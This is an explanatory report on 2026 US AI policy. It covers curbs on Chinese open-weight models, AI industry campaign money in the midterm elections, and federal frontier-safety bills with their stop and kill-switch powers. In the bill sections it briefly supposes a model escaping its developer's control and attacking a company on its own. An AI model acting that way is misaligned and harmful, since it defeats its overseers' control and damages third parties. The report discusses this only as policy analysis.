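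OpenAI's signature became more controversial when the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* repeats this claim but includes no response from OpenAI. Amodei had denied seeking a ban on open weights, though he openly wanted action against distillation. The *Times* report may be accurate even if neither company lied, since sanctions for distillation would restrict Chinese models and the letter that OpenAI signed did not defend Chinese models by name. By Yandle's test for bootleggers, OpenAI's signature on the startups' letter, which explicitly requested access to foreign models, would have been much better evidence of support for open competition.

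### What the government did after July

The administration did not impose a general ban. By mid-October it had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic tried to protect itself the same month by stopping users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning.

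The secret framework for reviewing new models apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objected that this would exempt capable models from Meta and the American startup Reflection AI as well as the Chinese ones. If so, the exemption seems backwards, because a review before release is most valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. The exemption does spare open developers the delays that closed ones have faced.

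In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, including through data centres in other countries. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the previous week, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led a company suspected of diverting chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The coalition lost the most prominent defender of open weights at a bad time.

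Chip controls are closer to what Amodei wanted than to a ban on models. They are also easier to enforce, because a developer needs computing power to train a model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce those risks if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

Ball's prediction was partly coming true by late November. Three people told Reuters that officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The report described this as a "name and shame" campaign that would avoid new restrictions. One likely target was Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that it ran its few Chinese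 models through American providers, which kept its data separate. That addresses the risk of sending data to China, but the models could still have hidden flaws. The government might also have to disclose its own use of Chinese models, since Reuters had found an Alibaba model on a federal website for searching proposed regulations.

Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed firmer measures on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. Their report recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to pay for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei equipment, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap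 and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace.

The chairmen also describe attacks on several South Korean banks in September and October in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool driven by a DeepSeek model. These attacks are better evidence of danger than a laboratory test. But estimating the marginal risk requires knowing whether the intruder could have carried them out with other tools. Keeping DeepSeek out of American offices would not have prevented the attacks, because it was the intruder who used the model.

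The comparison with Huawei fits the risk of dependence better. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, which could leave American companies relying on old versions. The chairmen accept that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance, and they recommend building one. Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam are the leading candidates. Without a competitive American model, companies that gave up Qwen or Kimi would generally have to pay more or accept weaker results.

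## Lobbying and campaign money in the 2026 midterm elections

Several participants in the dispute over Kimi K3 also tried to influence who would write the next American AI laws. Meta, Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz's founders, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman all funded political groups before the elections of 3 November 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million. The main industry group's one declared opponent lost in June. But in November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and dozens of them had campaigned against technology companies.

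### The committees and their donors

Much of this money went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can also do some election work, but they do not have to name their donors. If one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the public sees only the nonprofit's name.

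Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, funds two super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. The network later added Building the Future, which backs candidates who favour data centres. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. It says it supports regulation, but its main opponent, Public First Action, accuses it of privately fighting regulation outright.

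The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's filing for the year showed $50.3 million, according to NOTUS. Pledges and gifts to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, may account for the difference. By 14 October 2026 the main committee had received about $76 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Adding up the receipts of the network's committees counts money again when one committee passes it to another. Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million seems to count at least $5 million twice.

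Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the rival Public First network, which wants stricter regulation. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Axios reported on 30 June that Public First Action said it had raised $80 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so a large part of the money probably came from donors the public cannot identify. Anthropic announced another $20 million in July.

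Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its donations to the network can be used to influence any federal, state or local election. In Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, a company spokesperson said that the first donation came with a ban on using it in federal elections. News reports often describe the network's campaign advertising as Anthropic's, but this is not quite accurate given these restrictions. The donations can still help campaigns indirectly, because a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Anthropic's staff also gave money without that restriction. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $1 million from Dario Amodei and nearly as much from an engineer at the company among the gifts to the network's lead super PAC.

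Meta concentrated on the states, putting $65 million into two committees, one for California and one for other states, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). A Meta vice-president told Quartz that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened innovation. But both committees were still inactive by June, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, and Meta's smaller committees for Texas and Illinois had spent only $1.9 million. A pro-Trump group, Innovation Council Action, was supposed to spend $100 million, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of it spending on federal elections.

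| Network | Largest named sources | Reported spending for or against federal candidates | Policy it wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | $37.3 million | A national framework that overrides state AI laws |
| Public First | Anthropic (not for elections), Amodei and other AI company staff | About $26.4 million | Stricter rules, with transparency and safeguards for powerful models |
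| Meta's committees | Meta | Concentrated on state races | Fewer and less burdensome state AI laws |

The networks' own totals are higher. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports at least $54 million for Leading the Future and $63 million for Public First, the latter by the group's own count, which nobody outside the group can fully check. These figures probably include staff, issue advertising and other costs that do not count as spending on a particular candidate.

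It is also hard to tell who received the money. In May, the Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had hidden their real suppliers by paying them through shell companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that more than $30 million was paid through newly created Delaware corporations.

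### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future opposed only one candidate in the election, Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Its campaign against him followed the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Both campaigns were partly meant to warn other politicians.

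Bores was never the favourite. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Governor Kathy Hochul, who both endorsed him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Bores had a 10% chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025.

Think Big spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Many of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, the data-analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees. Bores said he had left over the company's work on immigration enforcement. The attack was strange coming from Think Big, since one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. But Democratic primary voters in Manhattan were more likely to dislike a link to deportations than a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans.

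American Mission also avoided mentioning AI to Republicans. Its advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A voter could have seen either advertisement without learning that AI investors had paid for it because of their views on AI law.

The attack on Bores brought in money from the other side. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). A committee funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, added $3.3 million, and another with donors from the AI safety movement added $2.5 million. Together they spent nearly $21 million for Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. But the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind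 Lasher, so the two main candidates had roughly similar amounts of outside money on their side.

Bores campaigned on AI, proposing mandatory independent testing for frontier models and a possible "kill switch" for use in a catastrophe. In April he also proposed a tax on AI to fund payments to people who lost work. Lasher talked about AI less, but he supported a national moratorium on building data centres and limits on government surveillance with AI.

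Lasher won on 23 June with 39.1% of the vote to about 34% for Bores, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time*. Polls had put Bores nine points behind in April and within four points, or ahead, in May. Much of the money supporting him arrived late, when the race was close, and there is little sign that it helped. The attacks may not have had much effect either. They made Bores nationally known, and his chances on Kalshi had risen to 31% by the day before the vote.

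In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" interested in the race that he would not take his cues from either. Leading the Future also lost some support because of the campaign. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among the group's donors, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days at the end of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against this kind of spending.

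The group may still have achieved its aim if other legislators became more cautious. Election results can't show whether they did, because legislators who decide not to sponsor a bill leave no record of the decision. Bores said the attacks had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

### Wins, losses and safe seats

At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won, according to NDTV Profit's count shortly after the election, when two races were still undecided. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First supported won. By these totals, the industry group seems much more successful, but it had mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway.

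Some of the group's early primary victories were in races that "were never close", according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. The group also supported front-runners whom Trump had already endorsed, such as Kevin Hern in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). Public First's Republican committee also spent about $808,000 on Hern, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Readers can infer almost nothing about AI policy from a candidate's result when both networks support the same favourite.

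By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future did badly in those. Its largest general-election expenditure was $5.2 million for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republicans it supported in competitive House districts in North Carolina and Montana also lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, wrote that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost, which is hard to reconcile with the overall count unless Stan left out safe seats. Democrats also did very well that year, and some of these candidates would probably have lost regardless of their views on AI.

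Public First's claim to success is weaker than its celebrations suggested. It spent more than half of its reported money on Bores. In Florida it spent about $1.6 million supporting Scott Singer and attacking a rival for the Republican nomination, but Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in his primary. Its best results were probably the victories of two state legislators with records on AI, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But Wiener was already well known in San Francisco, where he was running.

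A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost to another candidate it supported.

Politicians who receive the industry's help do not always support its positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Representative-elect Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, wants federal "guardrails". The spending may still get the industry a hearing when members like McAdams decide on the details of a bill.

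### Lobbying after the votes are counted

Companies lobby all year, and they have many more members to persuade in the new Congress. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together hired 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One in *Paying for Power* (The Reform Compass). Lobbying budgets can still be small compared with campaign spending. Nvidia's, for example, rose to $4.9 million, which was less than Leading the Future spent on Graham alone.

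Comparing only the federal lobbying totals of developers and safety groups misses much of what both sides spend to shape policy. Lobbying reports mainly cover direct efforts to influence federal officials. They generally leave out advertising that asks the public to contact Congress, and lobbying in state capitals, where most of the frontier laws have passed. The reports capture even less of the work of safety groups, much of which is research and public education. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, for example, was for education and policy work, most of which need not appear in a lobbying report.

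### What voters said about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

The second result is easy to overstate because the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried about electricity bills would give the same answer as one worried about engineered pandemics. Respondents also did not have to choose between AI and other issues. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), published just before the election, said that voters were wary of AI but did not yet rank it high among the issues that decided their votes. Both findings can be true, since people can call many things a major factor.

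Public opinion is clearest on data centres because people voted on them directly, passing more than 40 local measures to restrict them in November. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat in 2024, won back a Senate seat in Ohio partly by appealing to unease about data centres, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas partly in the same way.

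These votes are weak evidence of support for rules on frontier models. Safety tests would not lower electricity bills, and a town can block a data centre without changing what OpenAI may release. Worries about jobs can also be addressed by other policies, such as Lasher's wage insurance or Bores's payments. Some politicians combine the causes. William Lawrence, newly elected in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development, but we can't tell from his victory how many of his voters wanted the pause.

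Two-thirds of voters expect AI to do harm, which suggests that a candidate can support strict rules on it without much fear of the public. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. But these voters may have no view on whether the law should require a licence, an audit or a published safety plan, and politicians will have plenty of room to choose the mildest.

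### What the Democratic majorities can do

From January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will chair every committee and decide which bills get a hearing. They can also demand documents and testimony, which may matter sooner than any law. A committee could ask for the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models, though the administration might refuse. Democratic senators have already demanded to know why Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive 11 days after resigning.

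The Democrats' majorities are too small to pass most laws without Republicans. Even if all Democrats agreed, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required in the Senate. To override a Trump veto if every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to the Senate hurdle after the election. A well-funded group can stop or weaken a bill much more easily than it can get one passed.

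Democrats also disagree about AI regulation. Leading the Future spent $10.3 million supporting Democratic candidates, including Jimmy Panetta of California, who wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". The party has not decided who will handle the issue. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority.

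The results will probably affect AI policy sooner in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. They also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. States can pass and enforce AI laws without 60 senators or the president's signature. A federal law overriding state rules would remove that power, so the industry now has more reason to want one and Democrats in Congress have more reason to refuse.

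## The federal bills of 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but it had several detailed bills to consider. Over the year, the proposals moved from auditing companies' own safety plans towards letting the government stop a dangerous model. The newest bills also leave stronger state laws in place, although the industry had wanted a federal law mainly to override them.

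### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the June draft

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes close to licensing because it would keep covered models off the market until they had been tested. The Department of Energy would run the tests, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department is a fairly natural choice because its national laboratories run some of the world's largest computers and have long experience with nuclear weapons.

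On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that relied on private auditors instead. Under their Great American AI Act, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would publish a safety plan, and licensed auditors would check every six months whether the developers followed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the auditors would have full access to a developer's records, staff and systems. Each violation could cost the developer $1 million a day. CAISI would oversee the system and receive $300 million over three years.

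In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies build AI models. Both the freeze and the audits would then expire unless Congress renewed them. The freeze would cover more than catastrophic risk. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that, according to Trahan's office, it would reach California's law on disclosing training data and parts of SB 942, which requires hidden marks in AI-generated media.

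Trade associations and campaigners mostly liked different parts of this compromise. Hendrix reports that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised its preemption clause. NetChoice worried that the audits would expose trade secrets, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

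Safety groups liked the draft's audits but objected to preempting state laws in exchange. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought the preemption made it harmful overall.

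State legislators also objected. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter predicting that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge all kinds of state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act of July

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's rules on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with two Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

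- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks when deploying it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. This tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- A "very large" developer must also hire an independent verification organisation for continuous assessment. This tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

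The yearly auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework. The verification organisation must judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is demanding, but the benefits of a popular model are large and fairly easy to describe, so they might seem to justify a considerable risk of disaster.

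A new under secretary of commerce would license these organisations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the under secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if the models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. An organisation that is too lenient could therefore lose its business, which partly offsets the temptation to please the company that pays it.

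The bill's most important addition would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings, last up to 90 days and be renewable only on new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

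No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That clause seems designed to prevent a repeat of the June directive against Anthropic's Fable. It might not fully work, because an official could still cite other grounds.

The July bill would override state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, including the California, New York and Illinois laws that its summary lists as targets. It would preserve state laws that protect minors, laws of general application and rules on how people use AI. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law.

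This narrower preemption won the bill some support. Fathom, which had sponsored California's SB 813, welcomed the idea of a competitive verification market, and the Alliance for a Better Future called the bill "a serious step forward", according to Capitol Releases. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, preferred its uniform standards to a patchwork of state ones, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But ARI still wanted major changes, according to its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

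In September, news leaked of a Senate draft that took a similar approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions, much like the one in SB 1047. It can cover new dangers without a new law, but companies may not know what it requires until a court rules. Overriding state laws was the obvious inducement for an industry that had fought such a duty in California. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive bill.

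### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft puts a framework the company published in June into legal language. The framework covers companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and let outside evaluators examine them.

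The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

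Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft within days. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to have a licence, but the draft would let them register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, as Hashim reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The draft bars companies from tying payments to the results, but a company could still choose a lenient evaluator the following year.

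The court procedure caused the most anger. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

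The draft would also freeze the rules at an early stage. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and because the draft overrides state laws, only Congress could adopt stricter rules. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a bill displacing state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can change over time. Hashim did find some of the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

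Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

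Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, since officials had forced it to withdraw its best-known product four months earlier. The FRONTIER Act also offers a hearing and court review. The main difference is that the act lets the secretary stop a model before defending the decision, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was more afraid of a government that singled it out than of one too weak to enforce rules on everybody. The draft would also displace the California and Illinois safety laws that the company had supported.

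On 30 November Dario Amodei published a much stricter outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still rejected a full pause because he thought authoritarian states might get ahead, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

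It is unclear how much of Amodei's outline will enter Anthropic's draft. Common Dreams judged the outline more detailed and its limits more explicit than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI had proposed. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called that week for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

### The bills of November and December

On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Obernolte did not formally join the revision, though Trahan said they were still talking. On the same day Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act, and they released draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act that week.

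All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ most in how much of the work officials would do themselves. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standard and relies on private evaluators. MONITOR also uses private evaluators but requires approval before each release, which makes it a true licensing bill.

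The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these rules would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

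Commenting on a June blueprint for frontier regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that compulsory government tests matter only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. But it also noted that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the government might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. The European Commission's evaluation unit, with 36 people, shows how easily a legislature can create testing powers without funding the experts needed to use them.

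| Proposal | Who is covered | Testing and standard | Who can stop a model | Liability and fines | State frontier laws | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal, 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | No operation without clearance | $1 million a day without clearance | – | – |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Licensed auditors, using the company's own plan | – | Up to $1 million per violation a day | Frozen for three years | – |
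| FRONTIER Act, July, revised in November | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers in July | Licensed evaluators; benefits must outweigh risks in the July text | Commerce secretary, by temporary order in the July text | Up to $10 million a day for defying an order in the July text | July: overridden. November: stronger ones survive | May require a new risk assessment in the July text |
| Senate draft, September | AI companies | – | Federal government | Duty of care | Overridden | – |
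| Anthropic's draft, October | The largest developers, by revenue or research spending | Self-certified evaluators; no federal standard | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | – | Overridden | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Frontier developers | Government evaluators and standards | Commerce secretary | Liable for a model's unintended acts against others | Stronger ones survive | Tests before any deployment |
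| MONITOR Act, December | Developers of advanced models | Private evaluators | No release without federal approval | – | Stronger ones survive | Needs approval, as any release does |

A dash marks a point on which the published accounts of a proposal give no detail.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed a simpler remedy, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others, so it might not have covered that attack, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

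Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed compulsory reviews of AI models by the National Security Agency. Developers would have to wait 30 days, or 60 if the agency extended the review, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That rule addresses the old complaint that a slow licensing office can hold up a safe product indefinitely, but it also means that a developer could release a dangerous model because an overworked agency hadn't finished its review. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further and proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence".

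### One dangerous model under four bills

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model in two weeks, and an evaluator finds that it could help someone carry out a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage.

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who judged a risk imminent would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then prepare its own case and take it to a judge. An order blocking release would do little harm to users, since nobody depends on the model yet, but the developer could argue that a danger is not imminent while the model stays on its own servers. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but without one the developer could probably release the model on schedule.

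The revised FRONTIER Act still lets the government block a model. If it keeps the July procedure, a licensed evaluator would have the same 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could stop the release on preliminary evidence, and could do so without warning if the danger was too imminent to give one. Two weeks would therefore be enough time to stop a release. The government would then have 45 days to support a longer order.

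The developer might reply that criminals could already get similar help from a free Chinese model. This defence might not work under the July text. The text counts help with a cyberweapon only if that help "is not publicly available", but a separate exception for public information does not take into account what other AI models can provide. That exception suggests the drafters did not want developers to defend a dangerous model by pointing to another one.

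SAFE would probably catch the problem earliest, because government evaluators would test the model before the company's own staff began using it. If the model failed the federal standard, the secretary could block its release. In the first 18 months, before most of the standards applied, the secretary could still use the emergency power. If the model escaped and attacked a company on its own, the developer would be liable for the damage. It is less clear that the developer would be liable if a criminal used the model to attack the company, since the attack would be more the criminal's act than an unintended act of the model.

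Under MONITOR, the developer could not release the model without approval, so officials could block it without proving that a disaster was close. That makes MONITOR the most reliable of the four against this model, but also the most likely to delay a harmless one. Free-market groups such as the Abundance Institute had already objected to any requirement for approval before release, so they would probably find MONITOR the hardest of the four to accept.

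### If the developer wants to publish the weights

Publishing the weights would make the two-week deadline much more important, because no order could recall the copies afterwards. It would also make the danger easier to prove, because the developer could no longer cite its filters as a defence.

The July FRONTIER text does not ban open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, and it lists the release of weights as a change that may call for a new risk assessment. It also requires large developers to protect their "nonpublic" weights, which implies that they may choose to publish others. In this example, the secretary would have to act before publication. A 45-day order would only postpone the release, unless the government used the time to impose a longer ban or the developer found a way to remove the capability.

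Under the July bill, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years need a verification organisation, so a startup could openly release a very capable model without one. The startup would still have to publish a risk report, and the secretary could issue an order, but an independent organisation might never have checked the model for dangers. Anthropic's lower thresholds would probably cover more of these smaller companies.

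Under Anthropic's draft, the judge might have only a few days to make an irreversible decision. Calvin's objection to the draft's one-sided test matters most here, because a delay costs the developer some money, while a mistaken release could do permanent harm.

SAFE and MONITOR both apply before a model leaves the company, which suits open weights better than rules that apply after release. SAFE's liability rule is harder to apply to open weights, because someone else may have modified the copy that causes the damage. SB 1047's drafters needed several attempts to decide how far a developer should be responsible for modified copies, and SAFE's sponsors will probably face the same objections. None of the four bills could do much about a foreign developer that published its weights abroad, although officials could act against American companies that hosted the model.

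### Why the new bills leave stronger state laws in place

Six months earlier Trahan had accepted a three-year freeze on state laws about building models. Democrats' gains in the November election help explain why she changed her position. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, had said in 2025 that federal rules could override state ones if Congress set a reasonable standard. After the election he said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter rules than the federal standard.

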